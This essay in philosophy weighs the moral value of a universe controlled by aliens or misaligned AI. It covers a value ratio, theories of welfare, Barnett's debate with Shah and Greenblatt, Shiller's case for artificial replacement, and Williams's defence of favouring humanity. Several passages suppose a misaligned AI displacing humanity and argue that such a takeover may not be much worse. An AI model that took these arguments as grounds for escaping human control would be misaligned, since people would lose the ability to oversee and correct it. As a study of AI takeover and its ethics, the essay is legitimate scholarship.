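# Impartial and human-centred views on the value of non-human civilizations

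## What it means to value resources that others control

Alien civilizations, or AI systems with goals their makers did not want, may one day control much of the reachable universe. The value of such a future is an ethical question that depends heavily on facts. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about its value because they hold different views about whose lives matter and what makes a life go well.

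Suppose a galaxy 200 million light-years away is uninhabited. Humans or their descendants might settle it, or an alien civilization might get there first. A misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers would want it to have) might displace humanity on Earth and then settle the galaxy for its own purposes. Or nobody might come, and the stars would burn out unused. The problem is to decide how much each of these outcomes is worth.

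In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2022) considers how good or bad the future could be in the region that Earth-originating life could reach before it met the cosmic horizon or the defended border of an alien civilization. He sorts outcomes into seven bins, from "Strong Utopia", which realizes at least 95% of the future's potential value, to "Strong Dystopia", which is about as bad as physics allows. An empty region marks the line between acceptable and bad outcomes. A region full of tiny lifeless squiggles is just acceptable, since it is no worse than an empty one.

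### The value ratio

Human use and no use at all give two fixed points, and two points are enough for a scale. Set the value of a unit of resources (matter, energy, space) at 1 when humans control it and at 0 when nobody uses it. Resources are foreign-controlled when some agent other than humanity or its chosen successors decides their use. The value ratio is then

*r* = (value of a unit under foreign control) ÷ (value of the same unit under human control).

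If *r* is above 1, the galaxy is more valuable under foreign control than under human control. If *r* is between 0 and 1, foreign control is worse than human control but better than leaving the galaxy empty. If *r* is below 0, foreign control is worse than leaving it empty.

In an invented example, humans would create 1 unit of value from a galaxy, and *r* = 0.4 for aliens. If aliens get the galaxy instead of humans, 0.6 units are lost, but if they get it instead of nobody, 0.4 units are gained. Aliens and AI systems need separate ratios, and the difference between the two can matter as much as either. If the ratios are instead 0.6 for aliens and 0.1 for a misaligned AI, the AI destroys 0.9 units by taking the galaxy from humans and 0.5 units by taking it from aliens.

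Nobody knows how any of these civilizations would behave, so the numerator and denominator are both expected values, averages over the possibilities weighted by their probability. If there is an even chance that aliens are worth 0.9 or −0.3, then *r* is 0.3, even though neither possibility has that value. *What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth ...*, a forum post on a planned research project about aliens, uses the same quantity, "expected utility per unit of controlled resources", and specifies that it should include the effects of trade and conflict with other civilizations. Including these effects matters for the AI case because an AI whose own goals are worthless might still produce something good as part of a bargain with someone who wants it.

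The denominator needs as much scrutiny as the numerator. It is the value of what humans would actually do, on average, which may be far below the best anyone could do. Soares expects humans who somehow never built superintelligent AI to do drastically worse with the same region of space than humans who had a friendly one, so the same aliens would have a higher *r* when compared with the first group. The ratio is above 1 whenever humans would waste more of the potential than the other civilization would.

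The scale also assumes that human control has positive value and that an unused galaxy has no value of its own. Someone who expects human settlement to bring more suffering than happiness would be dividing by a negative number, which would reverse the sign of every value on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* describes a world that contains a single Vermeer painting and no one to look at it, and many people feel that this world is worth something. Anyone who feels the same about unvisited stars would have to move the scale's zero point.

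### Whose good counts, and whose standard judges

Discussions of alien and AI futures often conflate two questions: whose good counts toward the total, and what standard to use in judging what is good.

Whose good counts depends on which beings are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. The Cambridge University Press text *Moral status* ties this status to having interests. Things can go well or badly for a being with interests, but not for a painting or a car, so neither of those is a moral patient. By that test, a sum of everyone's good includes the good of any alien with interests, however strange, but self-copying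 probes without interests add nothing to it, even if they fill the galaxy.

Whose standard determines what is good is a further question after whose good counts, and the two answers can differ. Imagine aliens who can be happy but regard happiness as a distraction and prize large, perfectly symmetrical crystals instead. Under human control, a galaxy would produce 100 units of happiness. The aliens could match that, but they choose 10 units of happiness and a great many crystals. Suppose a human judge gives alien and human happiness equal weight and sees no value in crystals. For her, *r* is 0.1. She is fully impartial about whose good counts, but she judges what is good by a human standard, or at least by her own. By the aliens' standard, their galaxy might be worth much more than the human one.

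Soares openly holds this combination of views in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (Soares, 2023). He separates narrow desires, such as his own preference for vanilla ice cream, from broad ones, such as the wish that alien minds should find alien satisfaction in getting what they want. He would count a future of weird minds having weird fun as a win, but says the broad wishes "are still our values". People may think fondly of an ant-queen and hope that she gets what she desires, but this gives her no reason to think fondly of them. In a comment under the essay, a reader proposes a small amendment, that such values are "possibly" only ours. This is fair, because if there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful mind would find, human values may be the best available guide to them for a human making judgements.

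In *Cosmopolitan value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) combines the two answers. He writes that an alien civilization might look bizarre and empty of anything worth having, but that if humans really understood it and widened their concern, they would see a galaxy "no less to be valued than our own". This view extends concern to everyone but still relies on the judgement of humans, though better informed ones.

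The word "impartial" can describe whose good counts or whose standard is used to judge it. A comment under the post *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI ...* explains that for someone who believes in moral truths, an impartial agent looks for the best values there are. For someone who does not, the comment continues, impartiality means a kind of symmetry with aliens, so a person who values a thing only because humans value it should also value what aliens value. This second reading requires the standard itself to be impartial, which is a much stronger demand than counting everyone's happiness equally. The judge in the crystal example does not meet that demand. It is clearer to use "impartial" only for whose good counts, and to say separately whose standard is in use.

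### Three accounts of welfare

If what matters is how well lives go, a judge needs an account of what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Philosophers usually sort these accounts into three families, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being. Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so only experience matters. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even if this never affects their experience. Objective list theories hold that some things that make a life better, such as knowledge or friendship, don't consist merely in pleasure or satisfied desire.

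The three theories differ on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user the perfect illusion of, say, writing a great novel. On a simple hedonist view, the user lacks nothing. On a desire theory, the user lacks something, because they wanted to write a novel and have not written one. On an objective list theory, the user may lack much more, such as real achievement and real friends.

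The value of a foreign civilization can depend almost entirely on which account of welfare one uses. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, imagines a civilization of conscious paperclip-makers who take satisfaction in each new paperclip. A hedonist would consider that satisfaction as good as any other, but would see no value in it if the paperclip-makers weren't conscious. On a preference-based view, Barnett notes, it should hardly matter whether they are conscious. An objective list theorist would want to know whether they understand anything or love anyone.

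Barnett argues that a desire for paperclips, considered alone, looks no less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch, so it should not be dismissed as too silly to count. John Rawls described a human case that raises the same puzzle, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some people accept that this is the best life for her if she is informed and not neurotic, and they will find it hard to dismiss the paperclip-makers' desires.

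Views also differ on how much the quantity of faint pleasure matters. On Jeremy Bentham's simple form of hedonism, a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures would have a better life than a human being if it lived long enough. Many people reject this, however long the oyster lives. The same disagreement arises if many short lives replace the one long life. A civilization that filled a galaxy with dim, mildly contented minds could therefore have an *r* above 1 for a simple hedonist and close to 0 for someone who thinks that some goods outrank any quantity of faint pleasure.

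Most philosophers assume that one account of welfare fits every being whose life can go well or badly, perhaps including AI systems. Others, including Christine Korsgaard, think that humans and non-humans may need different accounts. If so, comparing a galaxy controlled by humans with one controlled by aliens also requires a way to convert between human and alien welfare.

### Reasons that depend on who is acting

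A parent has a reason to rescue their own child that a stranger lacks. Such a reason is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on who is acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* explains Thomas Nagel's test for agent-relative reasons with the case of phoning a friend. The test is to state the principle behind the reason in general form, for any person *p*, and check whether its condition mentions *p*. The reason is agent-relative if the principle is "If an act will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to do it", but agent-neutral if "*p*'s friend" is replaced with "someone". In Derek Parfit's terms, an agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims.

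The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status notes that a parent has two reasons not to kill their child. The first comes from the child's moral status and binds every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian. The second comes from being the child's parent, so it binds only the parent. This second reason does not make the child more important than other children.

The same reasoning applies to the galaxy. Someone who wants humans to have it may think that human lives are worth more than alien lives, no matter who is judging. If that is true, aliens who reason correctly should also want humans to have the galaxy. Or the person may think only that humans have a special reason to favour humans. Then aliens have an equally good reason to favour aliens, and the two sides can want opposite things without either being mistaken.

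If value is agent-neutral and a human correctly values alien control of resources at half as much as human control (*r* = 0.5), an alien who knows the same facts must value human control twice as much as alien control. If the reasons are agent-relative, each side can value the other's control at half as much as its own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons distinguishes agent-relativity from appraiser-relativism. An agent-relative reason depends on who acts, while under appraiser-relativism the truth of a moral judgment depends on who is judging. The entry also warns against assuming that every reason is a reason to bring about some outcome. For example, a rule against violent assault may forbid the act without requiring anyone to minimize the total number of assaults in the world. The value ratio measures only outcomes, so it can rank a human galaxy above an alien one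 without settling whether humans may take a galaxy from aliens who already live there.

### The four views, and what they leave open

Four families of views compete over what foreign control is worth.

- The impartial view holds that equal welfare or flourishing counts equally, whoever has it.
- Views that give special weight to humanity hold that human lives, or the survival of the human species, matter more than equal flourishing elsewhere.
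- Views that favour human-descended minds and chosen successors give the special place to whatever humanity grows into or deliberately hands over to, digital minds included.
- Views that judge by one's own values after reflection hold that a foreign civilization is worth whatever the person or group judging it would think after learning more and thinking longer, as in Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", his term for what a group would jointly want under such conditions.

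"Parochial" here is a neutral label for any view that privileges humanity, its descendants or one's own values. Speciesism is narrower and means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Peter Singer, who popularized the term according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral Status of Animals*, compares it to racism. A person who favours humanity's digital descendants over aliens is parochial but not necessarily speciesist. The views can also overlap, because they do not all answer the same question. Soares, for example, counts everyone's good and judges by human values, so he belongs to both the first family and the last.

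None of the four determines *r* without facts about the civilization in question, such as whether anyone there is conscious, how many minds a unit of resources supports, and what their lives are like. One commenter on the forum post about aliens gives most weight to whether the aliens are altruistic. Yudkowsky describes the dispute over paperclip-maximizing AI as "a difference of empirical predictions" in which both sides extend moral concern equally widely. Barnett and Soares fit that description fairly well. Both would welcome strange minds with good lives, but Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds, while Soares expects the AI systems now in prospect to leave the universe bleak and empty of fun.

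How much someone values resources that a foreign civilization controls can depend more on their factual beliefs about that civilization than on whether they are impartial. For a judge who cares about conscious welfare, a crude formula is *r* = *k* × *c* × *w*, where *r* is the value of a unit of resources under foreign control relative to the same unit under human control. Here *c* is the probability that the foreign civilization is conscious, *w* is the welfare it gets from a unit of resources if it is (with humans at 1), and *k* is the weight the judge gives to foreign welfare (1 for an impartial judge). An impartial pessimist with *c* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.5 gets *r* = 0.1. A parochial optimist with *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.9 and *w* = 1.2 gets *r* = 0.54, more than five times as much.

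## The impartial view that any flourishing counts equally

Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that from the point of view of the universe one person's good matters no more than another's, unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other. Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests similarly gives like interests the same weight, whoever has them. The principle does not require equal treatment. In one of Singer's examples, an earthquake leaves one victim in agony with a crushed leg and another in slight pain, and a rescuer has two doses of morphine. After one dose the first victim would still be in more pain than the second, so a rescuer who counts their pain equally gives the first victim both doses.

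Singer applied the principle mainly to animals, but it isn't limited to life on Earth. Seth Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, extends it to alien civilizations. He argues that species is an accident of birth, so being human is an arbitrary reason to favour humans. Pleasure in another species is still pleasure, and should count as much as human pleasure of the same intensity and duration. Baum also considers location arbitrary, so happiness a billion light-years away counts in full. A typical human life may still outweigh a typical chicken's, because humans live longer and have more complex minds, but an alien life may outweigh a human one for the same reasons.

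The fact that nobody chooses their species proves less than Baum needs. Nobody chooses their parents either, yet most people think they owe their parents something extra. The argument supports the narrower claim that pain is no less bad when an alien feels it, but leaves open whether humans may still side with their own kind, as Bernard Williams thought.

### Reasons to step aside

Baum expects any aliens that humans meet to be more advanced, because human civilization is very young by astronomical standards. Suppose the aliens could get twice as much happiness from a galaxy as humans could, so that *r* = 2. Someone who counts all happiness equally would want the aliens to have it. Baum extends this reasoning to humanity destroying itself to make room for them, which he describes as sacrifice for the greater good. Humans couldn't count on kindness from impartial aliens either. The aliens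 might decide that humans weren't worth helping, or remove them to make room for beings who get more from the same resources.

Baum's *Universalist Ethics in Extraterrestrial Encounter* (2010) describes two civilizations racing to be the first to commit suicide. In his later example, humans value good experiences and find that the aliens are better at having them, while the aliens value flourishing ecosystems and find that humans are better at maintaining them. Each side then wants the other to inherit everything. This can only happen if the two sides disagree about what is valuable or about the facts, because if they agreed on both, only the side that would make less valuable use of the space would have a reason to kill itself. Even when they disagree, the race looks like a mistake, because both sides could live and split the space, which would give each about as much, on average, as an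 even chance of winning.

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller made a similar case for artificial minds in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and bodies that age. His argument starts from a claim most people accept, that it would be wrong to do great harm to future generations for a comparatively small gain to ourselves, for instance by heating the planet, even though our choice also affects which people will exist.

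If a different climate policy would have produced different people, then the policy we chose hasn't lowered anyone's welfare, since the people who live on the hotter planet would otherwise never have lived. So the duty has to be something like a duty not to choose a future with less welfare over one with more, rather than a duty to avoid making particular people worse off. Shiller sees no good way to accept such a duty without also accepting a duty to improve the future when we can do so with little sacrifice, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans and might need fewer resources to live them. Shiller concludes that once we can make such beings, we should let humanity die out and leave them the planet.

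Shiller says nobody should force the change on people or kill themselves for it. Humanity would dwindle over generations as people had fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Anyone who wanted natural children could still have them. He calls replacement the good and decent thing to do but leaves open whether it is a duty. One objection is that humans could be improved instead. Shiller replies that building a good life from scratch is probably easier than repairing an old design, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. Another objection is that humans add diversity to the world. He replies that artificial beings could vary far more than humans do, and that a token human population would be enough if the species is worth keeping.

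The principle applies only where it requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, and the argument seems most open to attack on this point. Many people care a great deal about having grandchildren and about human projects continuing after their death. On a desire theory of welfare, frustrating those wishes makes them worse off, however comfortable their last years are. Shiller attributes such attachments largely to the kind of bias that also favours one's own sex or race, but that does not make giving them up a small sacrifice. He accepts that a sceptic may read the whole argument as a reductio of its assumptions.

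An impartial view is also compatible with reserving some resources for existing life. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose keeping Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and devoting the rest of the cosmos to producing as much moral value as possible. Baum estimates that a civilization that collected all the light of a billion stars for as long as they shone would have about 10²³ times as much energy as Earth offers. If that estimate is even roughly right, keeping Earth would give up almost none of the possible moral value.

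### Impartial does not mean indifferent

Shiller stipulates that his successors are conscious and lead excellent lives, but we can't assume this of whichever aliens or misaligned AI systems turn up. On this view, a galaxy is worth nothing if an AI has filled it with paperclips and no one is left in it, or if it is full of self-copying probes without interests. If the AI remains and has interests, it counts as one being, which is very little compared with the lives a galaxy could hold. (A desire theorist would also have to assume that the strength of one mind's desires can't grow without limit.) A commenter under *A reflection on the posts I have written* says that opposing speciesism does not oblige anyone to "accept literally any successor".

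The impartial view's verdict on cases between a flourishing civilization and a heap of paperclips depends on the account of welfare. For example, two civilizations might have members who want above all to sort asteroids by mass. The members of the first are conscious. They get half as much pleasure from a unit of resources as humans would, but satisfy 1.2 times as much desire because their wishes take fewer resources to fulfil. They have knowledge and achievements but no friendships. The members of the second plan, work and succeed in the same way but feel nothing. An impartial judge might value each civilization as follows (the numbers are invented).

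| Account of welfare | *r*, conscious sorters | *r*, unconscious sorters | *r*, paperclips and nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Desire theory | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Objective list | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The judge is equally impartial in every row, yet the value of the unconscious sorters ranges from nothing to more than that of humans. The 1.2 would fall to zero for a desire theorist who thinks that only a conscious being can want anything in the sense that matters. The 0.1 rests on the assumption that an achievement is worth a little even if nobody experiences it.

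Some people would also count things other than welfare. Baum values only experience, but he describes views on which healthy ecosystems or undisturbed lifeless places are valuable for their own sake. Someone who values only undisturbed lifeless places would consider any settlement of the galaxy a loss, whatever species the settlers were.

### Moral standing without consciousness

Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, doubts both parts of the common assumption that a being matters morally if it is conscious and doesn't if it isn't. In a December 2025 podcast interview published by Qureshi and Wiblin, he describes a creature, borrowed from the philosopher Andrew Lee, that lives fixed to the sea floor and experiences nothing except a faint brightness now and then. It has no thoughts, pleasures, pains or desires. Mogensen is inclined to think it has no claim on us, even though it is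 conscious, because it is hard to see what it could claim.

Consciousness may not be necessary either. A being with real desires can get what it wants or fail to, so it can arguably benefit or be harmed, and Mogensen thinks desire might not require experience. Desire may require emotion, but there are some reasons to think emotions can be unconscious too. If so, the unconscious asteroid sorters might have welfare, provided that something in them works like hope and disappointment, since planning alone might not be enough.

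Mogensen's other route to moral standing is autonomy, roughly the capacity to direct one's life by rational reflection. Many philosophers tie it to having desires about one's own desires, such as wishing one didn't want cake. An autonomous being might have a claim to non-interference even if nothing could be good or bad for it. But Mogensen suspects that autonomy requires consciousness, because a rational agent needs justified beliefs and experience may be what justifies them.

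The value ratio measures only outcomes, so it would leave out such a claim. If the aliens in a distant galaxy are autonomous but have no welfare, their *r* could be zero even if their right to their galaxy is as strong as our right to ours.

David Chalmers's "philosophical Vulcans" illustrate the same difficulty. They are conscious and have sophisticated intellectual and moral aims, but they never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill large numbers of them for a trivial benefit to a being with feelings. Mogensen agrees that nobody should kill millions of Vulcans to give a hamster a treat, but a strict hedonist has trouble explaining why.

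There may be no fact about whether silicon-based aliens feel pain. Mogensen sets out an argument for this using the example of someone who lives in a cabin, sees a blurred shape on a distant mountainside each morning, and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shapes are deer. One morning a robot deer walks by, and she has the same thought. Her thought may be neither true nor false, because she never settled whether "those" meant deer or anything that looks like a deer from the cabin. Humans might have picked out pain in a similarly loose way, by how it feels, without knowing whether they were referring to a state of the nervous system or a kind of computation. In that case, the question about aliens might have no answer for science to discover.

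### Barnett's case against preferring human control

Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives the most developed argument that an impartial person has no clear reason to prefer humans to misaligned AI. It argues against the common view that AI takeover would destroy nearly all the value of the future, and that preventing it therefore takes priority over almost everything else. The argument has four steps.

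1. Utilitarians want beings to have good experiences or satisfied preferences. It doesn't matter to them in itself whether those preferences are human. Making AI systems share human preferences, which is the aim of alignment research, is therefore neutral unless it has some further effect.
2. One such effect would be to make consciousness more likely, but Barnett sees little reason to expect this. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which AI systems could do too.
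3. Human control might also lead to more happy beings because some humans want to create them. But few humans are total utilitarians. People mostly breed animals in order to eat them, and they prefer to keep wild habitats natural even where animals suffer there. Barnett expects humans with obedient AI to spend most of their resources on consumption for themselves and their families. Any conscious AI workers would then be a by-product of making goods, and they seem about as likely to exist if AI systems are making goods for themselves.
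4. If the utilitarian reasons are this weak, something else must explain why people are so confident that human control is better. Barnett thinks it is attachment to the human species as such, and he rejects that as speciesist.

Barnett calls the value of alignment "plausibly approximately neutral" for a total utilitarian, and does not claim that AI control would be better. In the comments, he puts the chance that alignment work does harm by that standard above 30%, perhaps above 40%. He still supports useful alignment work because it protects people who are alive now. In 2025 he restated his premises in *A reflection on the posts I have written*, arguing that future AI systems will quite likely be moral patients and that it is arbitrary to discount them for running on silicon or for coming from deep learning instead of natural selection.

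The fourth step is a guess about motives, and there is some evidence against it. A commenter under the 2025 post reports a survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. The survey asked whether most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. Overall, 47% disagreed and 22.2% agreed, but among people who rated AI risk a top priority, 36.6% agreed and 29.6% disagreed. Many of the people most worried about AI are apparently not attached to biology. But they could still be partial to digital minds that humans choose to create.

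Barnett's octopus argument has also failed to persuade some readers. One commenter explains that many who expect nothing of value from misaligned AI think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards goals, and of joy, curiosity and consciousness as separate features that humans happen to have. On that view, consciousness could have evolved many times without being part of that ability. In the same thread, Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, suggests that pleasure and pain may have evolved to solve the problem of learning and acting with a single brain. In current AI systems, learning happens in a separate process from thinking, so they might not need pleasure and pain. Shah gave something along these lines a 20% chance and called the number "very made-up".

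### Optimised and incidental value

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objects to the third step. In his comments under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he predicts that the vast majority of value will come from people who are trying to create it, and very little from minds that exist because they are useful for making something else. A mind designed to have the best possible life could contain far more value per unit of computation than a mind designed to run a factory. Value that someone creates on purpose can be called "optimised", and value that arises as a by-product "incidental".

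Some utilitarians call the extreme case "hedonium", meaning matter arranged in whatever way produces the most well-being. A commenter under Barnett's 2025 post expects hedonium to be so much more efficient than working AI systems that most future well-being would exist in that form. In the commenter's view, it would then hardly matter whether the AI systems that built it felt anything.

Suppose that ordinary economic activity produces 1 unit of value per unit of resources, that deliberate optimisation produces 1,000, and that humans devote 1% of their resources to optimisation. Their average is then 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99 units of value per unit of resources, and 91% of that comes from the 1%. The same calculation for three foreign civilizations gives very different ratios.

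| Foreign civilization | Value per unit of resources | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Optimises nothing, but its ordinary activity is three times as valuable as ours | 3 | 0.27 |
| Optimises with 2% of its resources, by the judge's own standard | 20.98 | 1.9 |
| Optimises with 2%, by another standard that yields only 10 per unit by the judge's | 1.18 | 0.11 |

The last row reflects Greenblatt's guess that if two beings each tried to create the best experiences they could, one's results could easily be a hundred times less good per unit of computation by the other's standard. So even among impartial altruists, how good the results are depends heavily on whose standard is used.

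All of this relies on the figure of 1,000 for the density of optimised value. Optimised value outweighs everything else only if its density exceeds the ratio of ordinary to optimised resources, which is 99 to 1 when the optimised share is 1%. If deliberate optimisation were only ten times as good as ordinary activity, the human average would be 1.09 and the civilization in the first row would have an *r* of about 2.8. Nobody has measured this density, and nobody can until it is clear what makes an experience good and which physical systems have experiences. A large figure is plausible because people usually produce more of something by trying to than by accident, but there is no stronger evidence for it.

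Greenblatt also thinks that altruists could end up with more than their share of the computing power. Suppose that 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to create good lives on a vast scale and 90% want status. The status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the prettiest stars, and sell the altruists most of the computing power cheaply. If this works, it should also work in an AI civilization that contains some altruists, so it favours any civilization that has some over one that has none. It also makes Barnett's observation that few humans are utilitarians much less damaging to the case for human control, because a few may be enough to create good lives on a vast scale.

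Barnett answers that Greenblatt dismisses consumption too quickly. Wanting to be happy is also a preference, and an AI that gives itself an intensely good experience for selfish reasons adds as much to the total as one that creates a happy being out of altruism. This is correct, so optimised value includes selfish happiness. The remaining disagreement is about quantities. Greenblatt replies that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so the ten billion or so humans, each pursuing their own happiness, would use a galaxy very inefficiently. Greenblatt adds that AI systems trained by current methods would probably care about outcomes in the world and not about their own experiences. Barnett points out that the first argument can count against humans. Alignment might leave a small human population very rich, while a misaligned AI civilization might have far more members with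 less each, and a total utilitarian could well prefer the AI civilization.

### Known altruists and unknown AI values

Shah's main reply is that some humans are known to hold utilitarian values, while nobody knows what a misaligned AI would value, so it seems odd to expect utilitarian aims to do better under the AI. His toy model has a list of a million value systems, all of which human moral concepts can express. Humanity holds a thousand of them in equal measure, including utilitarianism, so a future under human control gives utilitarianism a weight of 1 in 1,000. A misaligned AI draws its values at random from the full list. If it draws *S* of them, the chance that utilitarianism is included is *S* in a million, and its weight if included is 1 in *S*. Its expected weight is therefore 1 in a million, whatever *S* is.

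The thousandfold gap comes from the assumption that the AI draws from the full list independently of humanity. Barnett expects companies to keep training AI on enormous amounts of human writing, and thinks the resulting values will resemble human ones even if they don't match. In Shah's model, that would mean drawing from humanity's thousand, which would make the expected weight 1 in 1,000, the same as under human control. If there is a 30% chance that the AI draws from the short list and a 70% chance that it draws from the long one, utilitarianism's expected weight is about 30% of what it is under human control. In this model, the dispute about utilitarians therefore depends on how closely an AI's values would track human ones.

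Barnett also expects utilitarian AI because creating many good experiences is a simple aim that many kinds of conscious minds might adopt, just as many civilizations might build pyramids. Shah doubts that simplicity explains why some humans are utilitarians. He thinks it matters that humans feel pleasure and pain and share one another's feelings. An AI may lack one or both of these traits, and he sees no particular reason to expect it to share others' feelings. When Barnett mentions human intuitions that AI systems might not share, such as the wish to leave nature alone, Shah answers that they might equally lack the utilitarian ones. Barnett concedes that there are "some weak reasons" to expect humans to be more utilitarian than misaligned AI. Shah thinks these reasons are much stronger than all of Barnett's arguments combined.

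Part of the disagreement is over what "unaligned" means. Barnett means any AI that doesn't share the exact preferences of its makers or users, just as employees don't exactly share their employer's, and he assumes that companies will keep training their systems to be helpful and easy to live with. Shah had a much stranger kind of AI in mind, and says he might well agree with Barnett about the milder kind. A single *r* for "misaligned AI" may therefore be an average over two very different kinds of AI.

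Barnett also asks why replacement by AI should be worse than the replacement of each human generation by the next. Human values drift too, since utilitarianism barely existed as a cultural force 500 years ago. Shah accepts that a future generation devoted to war and slavery would be bad, but he expects to have much more in common with future humans than with a misaligned AI. Greenblatt says he cares about what he would value after long reflection, and he expects thoughtful humans to reach similar values. Barnett asks why he would trust other humans but not AI systems to do that reflecting, and suspects that Greenblatt is distinguishing them by species. Greenblatt says he would be happy with AI systems that reached the same values, but he thinks they are less likely to do so.

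A commenter named caleb argues that utilitarians should support alignment even if Barnett is right about everything else, because it keeps options open. Humans who stay in control can hand the universe to AI later if that turns out to be best, whereas a takeover is hard to reverse. Barnett replies that this privileges human judgement, and that if we wait, people now alive will die before AI can help them. Greenblatt adds that the option has value only to those who expect humanity to use it well. This is true, but even a modest chance that humans would recognise a better successor and make way for it counts in favour of keeping the choice.

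The harshest reply to Barnett came from a commenter on *A reflection on the posts I have written*, who found his position hard to distinguish from the view that killing a population is fine if the people who replace it produce more welfare. The commenter took this as a reason to reject pure utilitarianism. Barnett denied holding any such view. He wrote that the death of every living human would be a devastating tragedy, but not "astronomically bad" in the sense of wiping out nearly all future value, because an AI civilization could still flourish afterwards.

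Derek Parfit held that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone is greater than the difference between the first war and peace, because only the second war also destroys the future. The forum post *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* observes that this depends on nobody else being there to take humanity's place. For someone confident that aliens would fill the same space with equally good lives, the last 1% of deaths would be terrible mainly for the people who died.

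## Views that give special weight to humanity

If the last humans died and equally happy aliens took their place, many people would think that the universe had lost more than those last lives. The best-known defence of this attachment to humanity is *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture that the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams gave late in life, published after he died in 2003. Williams argues that people may favour other humans just because they are human, without believing that humans are better than anyone else.

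### No cosmic point of view

Williams begins by giving up an older defence, which Renaissance writers mostly assumed, that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Petrarch's followers thought humans mattered because they were splendid, and Luther thought they mattered because they were wretchedly fallen, but both believed God cared what happened to them. Williams thinks that people who feel dwarfed by the size of the universe still share this assumption, because they imagine a cosmic test of importance that humans fail. He denies that there is any such test, or that the universe has a point of view from which humans could matter a lot or a little.

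Humans matter from the human point of view. People who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building rush to help without first asking how rational or self-aware those trapped are. Critics take this to imply that humans are more important than other creatures regardless of point of view. Williams replies that it need only mean that humans are more important to us.

Singer wants a better reason than "it's a human being" for treating the killing of a person as especially serious, and he points to capacities such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy. Williams asks why these capacities should matter morally if being human does not. If the answer is that we value them, we also value being human. Answering instead that the world is simply better for containing them relies again on the cosmic measure of importance.

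As a utilitarian, Singer would instead appeal to suffering, and many utilitarians correct for bias by imagining an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams calls this experience "an unendurable nightmare" and says that anyone guided by it would annihilate the planet, along with any other planet with as much suffering. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu answer that Williams's observer notices only pain, and that an observer who also took on every pleasure would want to destroy the planet only if suffering outweighed happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams, arguing that the pleasures would be little consolation to anything like a sane and decent person.

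Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument here, because the observer is a way of ranking outcomes and doesn't have to stay sane. But Williams also asks how a ranking of outcomes affects what each of us should do, and that question remains even if the ranking is correct.

Williams rejects Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe", but the impartial view doesn't need it. Some humans may simply value equal concern for all flourishing. Grau accepts that Williams has no real argument against a person who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such, except that these values have no firmer foundation than Williams's own. Williams therefore gives people permission to favour humanity, but doesn't show that impartial people are mistaken. Aliens could use the same argument to favour their own kind, so a value ratio below 1 that rests on it is agent-relative, meaning that it is a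 ratio for humans to use.

### Whose side to take

On Earth, no other species can argue with us, so the only question about other animals is how we should treat them. Williams ends his lecture by imagining creatures who could argue back. If they are hostile invaders, he thinks the ethical question is easy, because we defend ourselves. He finds it harder to say what we should do about kindly aliens whose faces seem to be seething with worms and who want to live with us, "rather closely".

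Williams's main story is about aliens who are pleasant to look at, benevolent and reasonable. They have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have, and have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture leads to instability. They therefore propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle, and he expects utilitarians to be among them. Others resist under the banner "Defend humanity".

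Williams then supposes that the same fair-minded aliens conclude that humans will never reform, and that this part of the universe will not improve until we are gone. He doesn't claim that they would be right, or that everyone who believes in universal principles would have to agree with them. But a collaborator who hesitated at this point couldn't be sure that the hesitation wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is then "Which side are you on?" His own answer is loyalty to one's species, which he compares to loyalty to a threatened culture. He says we already have this ethical concept but have had no occasion to spell it out, because no other species could use it against us.

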